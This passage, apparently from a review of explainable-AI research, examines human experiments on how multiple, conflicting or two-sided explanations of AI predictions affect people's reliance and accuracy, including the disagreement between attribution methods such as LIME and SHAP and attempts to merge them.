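Some participants in Alipour and colleagues' study complained of too much information, which supports this account, as does the number of questions people completed. Everyone had up to an hour to answer as many as possible. The group with all the explanations averaged about 56 questions, compared with 122 for people who saw only the basic heat map and 275 for people with no explanations. Part of the extra time went on rating every explanation, so these figures overstate how much reading slowed people down. They do show that a large set of explanations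 can slow people down without improving accuracy.

Casolin and colleagues also suggest that their combined explanation overloaded people, but they didn't test this. People who saw it don't seem to have given up on the AI, since they switched to its advice when it was right as often as people who saw plain examples. Extra effort also doesn't always make people perform worse. In Chen and colleagues' study, some participants found examples slower and harder to use than attributions, but most participants did better with examples.

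### More material as more support

People may also take more explanation as a sign that the answer is well founded. They would then accept more advice, both right and wrong, which lowers c but needn't change d'.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, offered people five kinds of explanation for an AI's advice on loan applications:

- a chart of how one feature affects the model's predictions in general
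- SHAP scores
- a counterfactual
- a what-if tool that gives the model's output for an edited application
- a path through a decision tree

The 306 participants each decided ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations, and another got them in a dashboard with a tab for each explanation method. Three more groups got the same explanations through a chatbot. One of these groups used menus, one used menus that also referred to the participant's own reasons, and one chatted freely with GPT-4, an older language model.

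| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menus | Menus with own reasons | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every group that saw explanations agreed with the AI more than the group that saw only its advice, and gave up far more of their own right answers. Each participant saw only three wrong suggestions, so individual scores for self-reliance are coarse, but the differences from the advice-only group were all statistically significant. Accuracy didn't change significantly. The AI was better at the task than most participants, so relying on it more helped about as much as it hurt.

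These results are hard to explain by the effort of reading alone. The people who talked to GPT-4 spent the longest on the study and were the worst at keeping correct answers. Some of that time went on typing and waiting for replies, but they don't seem to have skipped the explanations to save effort. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the model, as ranked by SHAP. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They write in their abstract that the chatbots led to better understanding than the dashboard, but they tested that hypothesis and found no support for it.

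Explanations clearly made people more compliant in this study, but the number of explanations may not have been the reason. No group saw only one kind, so a single SHAP chart might have had the same effect as all five methods.

The bird experiment allows a comparison of one kind of explanation with two. When the AI was wrong, people shown the combined explanation gave up 27.3% of their right answers, compared with 20.7% for people shown plain examples. This 6.6-point difference fits the idea that people take more material as more support, but if the groups were about equal in size, its 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 17 points. In the X-ray study, by contrast, adding a heat map to a written reason made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. A second explanation doesn't always persuade people further, and its form may matter more than the amount of material it adds.

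### Parts that cannot check each other

Seeing several explanations may also fail to help because their claims don't overlap enough for readers to check one against another. In the film review example above, the anchor, scores, edits and prototype could all be accurate, and readers couldn't use any of them to tell whether another was misleading.

The combined bird explanation had a different weakness, in that its parts repeated the same evidence. The researchers inferred from the similar highlighting on the three photographs that each explanation carried about the same information. If the AI had relied on something misleading, such as the branch behind the bird, both parts could have reflected it without conflicting.

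Most of the explanations in Alipour and colleagues' largest set also depended on one source, the heat map. The program used it to choose which objects to box, which relationships to diagram and which descriptions to print, so if the heat map was wrong, these were likely to be wrong too. One part, the map of important objects, came from a separate image-processing network that played no role in producing the answer. A conflict between this map and the other explanations therefore didn't necessarily reveal anything about the network that had answered the question.

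Participants in He and colleagues' study could check some explanations. If the counterfactual was that a smaller loan would reverse the decision, they could test it by entering the smaller loan in the what-if tool. Self-reliance still fell, but a successful check would have confirmed only the counterfactual, not that the decision was correct. The study included no deliberately false explanations, so it can't show whether participants would have caught one.

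Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, varied whether two explanations agreed. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, and in a second experiment also judged political claims. Content explanations covered a claim's wording, such as emotional language, and social explanations covered who had made or shared it. Some participants saw one kind of explanation, while others saw both kinds, which pointed to either the same verdict or opposite verdicts.

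In the COVID-19 experiment, two explanations that agreed improved accuracy more than either kind alone, while two that disagreed were no better than no explanation. Agreement also helped in the second experiment. The order of the explanations mattered for COVID-19 claims but not for political ones.

Agreeing and disagreeing pairs both contained two explanations, so the number of explanations can't account for the gap between them. Reading effort could still contribute if conflicting explanations take more work to reconcile. Gong and colleagues found that disagreement led some participants to examine the explanations and look for more evidence, while others relied on what they already believed.

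The benefit of agreement is also ambiguous, because two reasons for a correct verdict would raise accuracy whether people learned from them or were just more impressed by two reasons than by one. A study could separate these possibilities by showing people agreeing explanations of wrong verdicts, since those who were merely impressed would make more mistakes. A conflict between the explanations would not show that either was unfaithful, because a claim can have the emotional wording typical of misinformation and still circulate on trusted health forums.

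These experiments give good evidence that explanations can make people follow an AI more readily without making them better judges of its advice. The effort of reading the explanations is unlikely to account for this by itself, since the people who spent longest with them relied on the AI least critically. The experiments can't show whether adding more explanations strengthens the effect, because the one direct comparison in the bird experiment is too imprecise. They also didn't test whether overlap between explanations matters, since none compared explanations that could expose each other's errors with the same number that couldn't.

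## Data scientists and attribution methods that disagree

People in the experiments described so far rarely had to decide which of two conflicting explanations to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked people who build or study machine-learning models to make this choice. Participants usually noticed that two attributions for one prediction conflicted, but most had no good way to decide which to rely on.

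### What practitioners count as a disagreement

The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two routinely ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited participants through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so these figures may not hold for data scientists in general.

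Of the 25 participants, 24 thought that scores couldn't be compared across methods, because LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities. They compared the conclusions instead, and saw a disagreement when two explanations had different top features, ranked the same top features differently or gave a feature opposite signs. One participant recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted against refusing. This person would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, and so was judging which explanation made sense rather than which one described the model.

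Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Let A and B be the sets of k features with the largest scores, ignoring signs, in two explanations. Each measure runs from 0 to 1:

- Feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k, the number of features in both lists divided by k.
- Rank agreement = |{f in A ∩ B : rank_A(f) = rank_B(f)}| / k, which counts only shared features in the same position.
- Sign agreement = |{f in A ∩ B : sign_A(f) = sign_B(f)}| / k, which counts only shared features that push the same way.

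Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan, and a minus sign means that a feature pushed towards refusal.

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account balance (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Account balance (−) |
| 3 | Age (−) | Postcode (−) |

Balance and income are in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0. Only balance has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. The researchers also tried a less strict version of rank agreement, in which each shared feature scores 1 minus the difference in its positions divided by k. Balance and income each move by one place, so each scores 2/3 and the result is (2/3 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.44. How much two methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

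### How often real methods disagree

The researchers compared six attribution methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, work by altering the input. The other four use the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes as a feature changes. Vanilla Gradient uses the gradient unchanged, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients combines the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

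They applied the methods to two tabular datasets of personal data, a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. The tabular datasets were COMPAS, which has seven features and a reoffending risk score for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the German credit data. The table below gives some of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order reverses the other.

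| Data and model | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All six | 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| News sentences, neural network | All six | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs divided into regions, neural network | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation 0.90, feature agreement 0.95 |
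| Photographs divided into pixels, same network | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

The choice of features may matter a lot for the photographs, but the methods changed too, so either could explain the gap. Random error probably explains little of the disagreement on the tables of personal data, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing.

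For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two random rankings would share about 71% of their top five on average, so even a feature agreement of 0.75, the researchers' threshold for a serious disagreement, is barely better than chance. Random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.14 for COMPAS, but only about 0.02 for a news sentence of 44 words, so part of the apparent difference between tables and text comes from the number of features.

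The type of model also made some difference. On the tables of personal data, methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a much simpler model. They disagreed about equally over two kinds of model made of many decision trees, although the gradient methods can't explain those models. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may make different errors. If so, disagreement would be some evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

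But the pattern of disagreement on these tables also reflects what the methods measure. Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed more. A feature whose value is zero can get a large score from Vanilla Gradient, which measures slope, but always gets zero from Gradient × Input, and both scores are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share choices such as the baseline and how they alter the input. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

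Practitioners can't rely on a fixed list of methods that should agree. Krishna and colleagues found more agreement among gradient methods on text, but *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports contrasting results, and its authors warn against generalising across models and datasets.

### Choosing between two explanations

In the online study, 25 people with experience of machine learning compared conflicting explanations. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of bar charts. The two charts in a pair explained the same prediction by the COMPAS neural network, each using a different one of the six methods, and each showed a score for all seven features. Participants were told to assume that the network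 had correctly predicted a high risk of reoffending.

In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, and in only 4% they said the explanations completely agreed. The researchers chose the cases, so these figures don't estimate how often people meet conflicts at work. The paper also describes the selection in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the researchers chose cases with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

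When participants saw any disagreement, they chose the explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases, often because they wanted more information, didn't know which method to trust or would have asked an expert. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input.

Their reasons fell mainly into three groups:

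- The method had a better theory behind it or came from a more recent paper (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were better suited to data in tables (23%).

The reasons based on theory and data type had little to do with the explanations on the screen. Someone who always sides with SHAP will believe its explanation whether she sees it alone or beside another, so the second explanation can't help her detect whether SHAP's is misleading.

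Participants who relied on intuition did look at the content of the explanations, but they judged it by how plausible it seemed. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. If the network did rely on those features, a reader who preferred a more plausible chart would dismiss a warning of discrimination.

University professors were less loyal to particular methods in *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), a study that *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also reports. The 26 professors compared LIME, SHAP and a third explanation of predictions about which students would pass a course. Of the ten who judged explanations for the same two courses, eight trusted SHAP most for one course but only three did for the other, and only two chose the same method both times. The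 researchers concluded that the professors trusted explanations that matched their beliefs about what makes students succeed. The data scientists often chose an explanation for its method and the professors for its conclusion, but neither way of choosing tests whether the explanation is faithful.

Krishna and colleagues also asked the online participants how they dealt with disagreements at work. Nineteen people answered, and 14 of them had encountered any. Seven of the 14 used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were.

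According to the paper's introduction, 86% of the online participants used arbitrary rules or were unsure, but that is 12 of those 14 people, not of all 25. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 96%. Arbitrary rules were probably common among such practitioners in 2022, and such rules would let a company choose whichever explanation suits it.

Noticing a conflict is a different skill from knowing which explanation is wrong. Suppose someone sees 100 pairs of explanations, each with one faithful and one unfaithful. She notices every conflict, then tosses a coin to decide which explanation to reject. On average, she rejects 50 unfaithful explanations and 50 faithful ones, so her d' is 0.

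Conflicting explanations can still help a data scientist if they lead her to suspend judgement and investigate, as some participants who answered "it depends" wanted to do. But Krishna and colleagues didn't establish which explanations were faithful, so we can't tell from their results how often participants chose wrongly. Some may have chosen well by preferring SHAP.

### Merging explanations into a consensus

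One participant suggested combining the two explanations, and several researchers have tried to automate this. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) used ten attribution methods to explain how neural networks classified images. They divided each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, ranked the squares by importance using each method, and merged the rankings with voting rules.

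One of these rules, the Borda count, gives each feature points for its position in each method's ranking. Suppose three methods explain why a lender's model refused an applicant, and a feature gets two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Suppose also that the model relied mainly on the applicant's postcode, but only one method shows this.

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method | Another unfaithful method | Total |
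|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Account balance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The merged ranking is the same as the one from the two unfaithful methods. It puts the real reason for the refusal last, and a reader who sees only this ranking won't know that any method put that reason first.

Merging can help if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose three methods each pick which of two features mattered more, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If each method is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, taking the majority lowers accuracy to 35%.

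Xu and colleagues describe a similar condition. The theory behind their voting rules assumes that the rankings are independent and that each is a noisy version of one true ranking, π*. The probability of getting a particular ranking π falls as its distance d from the true ranking grows:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

The number γ sets how fast the probability falls. If γ is 1, a ranking at a distance of 2 is about 14% as likely as the true one. In the postcode example, two of the three methods are far from the truth, which would be unlikely under this assumption unless γ were small.

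Nobody knows the true ranking in practice, so the researchers used the merged ranking in its place. They merged only the top few explanations, choosing the smallest number whose distances from the merged ranking fitted the formula. This tests whether the methods scatter around their consensus as the formula predicts, but not whether the consensus is right. The researchers don't state how they ordered the explanations before taking the top few. If they ordered them by how well they performed when tested on the model, a faithful method that disagreed with the rest would be more likely to be included.

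The next table gives the classifier's accuracy after the researchers masked the 20 squares that an explanation ranked highest. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation, because hiding squares that matter to the classifier should cause more mistakes. The best single explanation scored 0.34 on everyday photographs and 0.52 on skin images.

| Voting rule | Photographs, all methods | Photographs, selected methods | Skin images, all methods | Skin images, selected methods |
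|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young method | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Merging the explanations from all ten methods usually gave a worse result than the best single explanation, while merging only the selected ones gave a better result. But when the researchers instead measured how often masking changed the classifier's prediction, the best single explanation did better on the photographs than every merged one.

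They also found that independence mattered little in practice, since training separate models on separate data didn't meaningfully change the results. But this mainly tests whether the models are independent, and attribution methods that share a flaw can repeat it on every model.

Xu and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show whether readers understand a merged explanation better or are misled by it less often. An earlier paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), used human judgements only as a reference, comparing heat maps with the regions that people had marked as important. The merged maps matched those regions better than the average method did, but no better than the best one. This comparison measures whether a map seems plausible to people, which doesn't establish that it is faithful to how the model reached its decision.

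A designer could give better methods more weight instead of counting all methods equally. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) calculates weights that improve the merged explanation's scores for faithfulness and robustness. In the postcode example, this could keep the other methods from outweighing the faithful one, but only if the faithful one scored well for faithfulness.

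Developers can train a model so that its explanations agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. The paper presents agreement as a sanity check on the explanations, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are faithful if developers have trained the model to produce it.

### Displaying the conflict

Other researchers keep the explanations separate so that users can inspect the differences. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that visually compares attributions with decision rules for a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The program turns each path through a tree into a rule, such as "if the loan lasts more than three years and savings are below 100 DM, predict a bad risk". It then calculates attributions with LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models.

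The display has a coloured grid for each attribution method, with a row for each feature and a column for each range of its values. Red means that, on average, values in that range pushed the model towards the chosen prediction, and blue means they pushed it away. A square in each cell shows how many rules for that prediction include the range, so users can look for places where the colours and squares don't match. Because the colours are averages over many cases, the display shows conflicts about the model's general behaviour, not about one decision.

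On German credit data, the rules and all three attribution methods linked savings below 100 DM to a bad credit risk. For a feature that recorded whether applicants had other instalment plans, the attribution methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite. Someone who saw only the attributions would have had no reason to question them. A merged ranking could also have hidden this conflict, because the three attribution methods would have outweighed the one set of rules, even though two of the three estimate Shapley values and so are hardly independent.

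But the conflict doesn't show that any of the explanations is unfaithful. The squares show how many rules include a condition, not how many cases those rules affect. A condition near the end of a path adds to the count even if few applicants reach it and its average effect on predictions is tiny. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found this problem in weather data, where one feature appeared in many rules but had little effect on the predictions.

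Two visualisation experts and one meteorologist tried the display on the weather data. Each had a single session, thinking aloud as they interpreted the display. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction. The meteorologist, who had no background in explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.

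These sessions were a first test of the design. The researchers had no comparison group, didn't include deliberately false explanations and didn't score whether the experts resolved conflicts correctly. An earlier display of conflicting attributions, *Visagreement* (2025), also received good reviews, but from only four experts.

Showing conflicting explanations side by side keeps visible a faithful one that merging might hide, but the reader still has to recognise it. XALIGN's designers expect users to resolve contradictions with their knowledge of the subject, and to investigate a method that keeps conflicting with both that knowledge and the other methods. In the postcode example, that method would be the faithful one. A loan officer knows that income ought to matter more than postcode, and the other two methods would support her view, so she could easily reject the only explanation that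 showed what the model was doing.

To avoid this, she would need to rerun the model with only the postcode changed, as in the earlier refusal letter case.

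## Arguments for and against the same answer

Attribution methods can contradict each other unintentionally, but some researchers create a contradiction on purpose by showing people an argument for an AI's answer beside an argument against it. In most of these experiments, people who saw both arguments accepted fewer wrong answers. It is less certain that they became better at telling wrong answers from right ones, because an opposing argument can also make people doubt a right answer.

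### Judging answers to hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. Each person saw eight problems, and the AI had got four of them wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

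- the answer only
- the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the long working that the model wrote before answering
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and an argument that it was correct
- the answer, reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

The researchers' main measure is false trust, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. They also report accuracy and how often people accepted right answers. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers rejected is therefore twice the accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted. For people who saw both arguments, this is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7, or about 53%. The last two columns of the table are calculated the same way from the published figures.

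| | False trust | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% | 0.58 |
| Summary | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% | 0.32 |
| Argument for | 43.9% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% | 0.54 |

People who saw both arguments had the lowest false trust and rejected the most wrong answers. The researchers conclude that only this display genuinely improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the reasoning trace were as accurate as those who saw both arguments. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted many more right answers and rejected nearly as many wrong ones. Measured by d', every kind of explanation improved discrimination, and the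 trace improved it slightly more than the two arguments did.

The researchers base their claim on a stricter test, which a display passes if people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they do with the answer alone. The summary also passes, by a small margin. In another of the paper's tables, which seems to include one more person in four of the five groups, people rejected 46.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 45.8% with the answer only. By those figures, the trace passes too.

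People were more willing to accept whatever the AI answered when they read the trace than when they read the two arguments, and this was the main difference between the two conditions. The criterion c, which measures this willingness, was −0.42 with the trace and about −0.19 with both arguments, almost the same as with the answer only.

The researchers claim more than their significance tests support. People who saw both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), but not than people who saw the trace (p = .933). They accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the argument for the answer (p = .017), but not significantly fewer than people who saw only the answer (p = .156).

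Even the significant results are fragile. In the fuller data, the raw difference in accuracy between showing both arguments and showing only the answer is 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 17.0). The p-value of .032 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Allowing for these differences usually widens the confidence interval, but the model's interval is narrower than the one from the raw counts. The paper doesn't mention a correction for multiple comparisons.

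### Doubt about right answers

The best way to measure the effect of adding an opposing argument is to compare people who saw only the argument for an answer with people who saw the arguments for and against it. Those who saw both rejected about 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also accepted about 7 points fewer of the right ones. Because half the answers were wrong, their overall accuracy was about 2 points higher, with a confidence interval from −7 to 12.

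If the AI were usually right, the loss would outweigh the gain. Let w be the share of its answers that are wrong. The opposing argument raises accuracy only if

11.5w > 7.3(1 − w),

which means that w must be more than about 39%. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be about 72% accurate with the argument for and 66% with both. A hospital might still prefer both arguments if accepting a wrong diagnosis did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

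Besides the presence of an opposing argument, the two groups also read arguments written under different instructions. The researchers told the model to explain why the answer "is correct" when it wrote a single argument, but why it "might be correct" when it wrote a pair. People who saw both arguments may therefore have read a more tentative case for the answer, which could explain some of their caution.

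An opposing argument can be weak. In one example, the AI had correctly worked out that an integral equals π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer was a list of mistakes someone might have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, or getting a sign wrong and arriving at π²/4 + 2. It included no evidence that the AI had made any of them. A language model can produce a list like this for any answer, so the list is no evidence that the answer is wrong. The reader has to check whether the AI made any of the mistakes.

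How much people knew about a problem seems to have affected which display helped. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows how accurate their judgements were.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
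| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Seeing both arguments worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, perhaps because they knew enough to check some of the possible mistakes. When people couldn't solve the problem, the trace led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower false trust than the two arguments did.

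When people claimed to know the answer, they were right least often if they had seen both arguments. Seeing both may have led some of them to abandon what they knew. But the percentages imply only 13 such judgements in this group, 8 of them correct, compared with 28 out of 35 in the answer-only group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The hotel-review experiment in *Dissenting Explanations* gives further evidence that people can lose as well as gain by becoming more doubtful. Its 178 participants each judged whether 20 reviews of Chicago hotels were real or written by someone who had seen only the hotel's name and website. They had help from a model that was wrong about 8 of the 20. About 45 people saw each of these displays:

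- the model's prediction only
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted by LIME
- the same prediction and highlights, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction, with the first model's evidence for both sides highlighted in two colours

People who saw the second model's prediction accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only the first model's prediction and supporting words (p < .001). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. The abstract of *Dissenting Explanations* describes this as reducing over-reliance "without reducing overall accuracy". But if accuracy stays the same, someone who rejects one more wrong prediction must also reject one more of the 12 right ones. The non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small net gain, but the study doesn't demonstrate one.

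The researchers later had 45 people judge the same reviews without any AI. These people were right 61% of the time, and their answers were much like those of the people who had seen two opposing predictions, differing significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. The people who saw opposing predictions seem to have reacted by setting the AI aside and using their own judgement.

Ignoring the AI did participants little harm here because the first model was right about only 60% of these reviews. The researchers had chosen reviews on which the two models disagreed, which made up 10% of their test set. On the whole test set, the first model was right 87% of the time. Ignoring it on every review would do people a lot of harm, but a system that showed a second opinion only when the models disagreed would prompt them to ignore it much less often.

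This choice of reviews also made the task harder in one respect, because the second model disagreed with the first on every review. Participants therefore couldn't use disagreement alone to identify the first model's wrong predictions. They had to compare the highlighted words, and a few reported just choosing the explanation that had more of them.

### The opposing argument and the verdict

People who saw the second model's explanation also read that another model had reached the opposite verdict. Knowing about the disagreement might have made them doubtful even without the second explanation. No group saw the opposite verdict alone, so the experiment can't show whether the second explanation contributed anything.

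Like the display with two models, the two-colour display showed evidence for both sides, but all of the evidence came from the first model. People who saw this display accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw the second model's opposing prediction (p = .009). Evidence for both sides was therefore not enough to produce the full effect, and the second model's opposing prediction probably accounts for much of the difference.

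A fact-checking experiment has the opposite problem, because its two-sided display left out the AI's verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. The participants were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. For each claim, the second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, the third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, the fourth saw the passages together with that verdict and explanation, and the fifth saw an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false.

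ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict 78% of the time. The table shows how accurate people were overall, on claims ChatGPT got right, and on claims it got wrong. People who saw only the claim or the passages didn't see ChatGPT's verdict.

| | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
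| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People given a single explanation were about as accurate overall as those given passages, and took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and just trusted ChatGPT.

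Si and colleagues report that seeing arguments for both sides significantly reduced this over-reliance, but didn't make people more accurate than reading the passages did. Part of the reduction probably came from hiding ChatGPT's verdict, so that people couldn't simply adopt it when it was wrong. To separate this effect from the effect of the arguments, the study would need another group that saw both arguments and the verdict. The science experiment avoided this problem by showing everyone the AI's answer.

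A bad opposing argument can also help readers. For example, ChatGPT generated an argument against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The argument counted proposed missions as visits and cited Neptune's 14 known moons as evidence that it did not have more than 13. A reader can spot the contradiction about moons without knowing anything about Neptune, and may then trust the case for the claim more, but a better writer of false arguments would remove this clue.

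### How much room there is to improve

Seeing arguments on both sides most clearly failed to help on tasks that people could already do fairly well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people, and roughly 100 in each group passed the screening and completed the task. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT.

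Everyone who worked with the AI saw its prediction and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation for the predicted answer, and some saw explanations for the two answers the AI rated most likely. For the reviews, these two explanations were words highlighted in two colours. Showing both was meant to stop people from accepting "positive" after an enthusiastic opening sentence and missing a negative ending.

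People did no better with explanations for two answers than with an explanation for one on any of the three tasks (p = .40 for beer, .42 for books and .68 for the LSAT). Adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not clearly help either. With beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the prediction.

Explanations supporting only one answer usually made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a pilot study of beer reviews with 50 people per group, this effect was weaker when people saw both sides. That fits the hotel review results, where extra caution prevented some mistakes and caused others.

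Bansal and colleagues tried to get the benefit without the drawback by showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. This divided the 50 reviews in each set as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, one side explained | 24 | 1 |
| Low confidence, both sides explained | 18 | 7 |

The display showed explanations for both sides on 25 reviews, which included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the confidence score. Being suspicious wasn't enough, because the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews and people still had to work out which seven predictions were wrong.

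Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the review data to find out how much an explanation could have helped. They compared people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each correct answer. The value of some information is

Δ = R − R₀,

where R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score with the information and R₀ is the score without it. If half the reviews are positive, R₀ is 50%. If a perfect reader could classify 95% of the reviews correctly (an invented figure), the reviews would be worth 45 percentage points.

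An explanation that a program computes from the review and the prediction tells this ideal reader nothing new, because the reader already has all the information in both. Real readers overlook things, so an explanation can still help them, but only with what they missed. In the invented example, people who already reached 89% could gain at most 6 points.

Guo and colleagues found that the explanations of both labels contained almost no information about the right answer that people hadn't already used in their decisions. The effects on accuracy were correspondingly small. Explaining both labels changed accuracy by 0 points for book reviews (95% interval −1 to 1) and by −2 points for beer reviews (−3 to −1), so it may have done slight harm in the beer reviews. Explaining only the predicted label changed accuracy by 1 point for book reviews and −1 point for beer reviews.

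People have more to gain when they are poor at the task. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, which people find hard to recognise. Words highlighted by LIME raised accuracy by 10 points (7 to 13). Randomly highlighted words, which carried no information about what the model had used, still raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). People's decisions improved without faithful explanations, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system.

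### Whose reasoning the arguments describe

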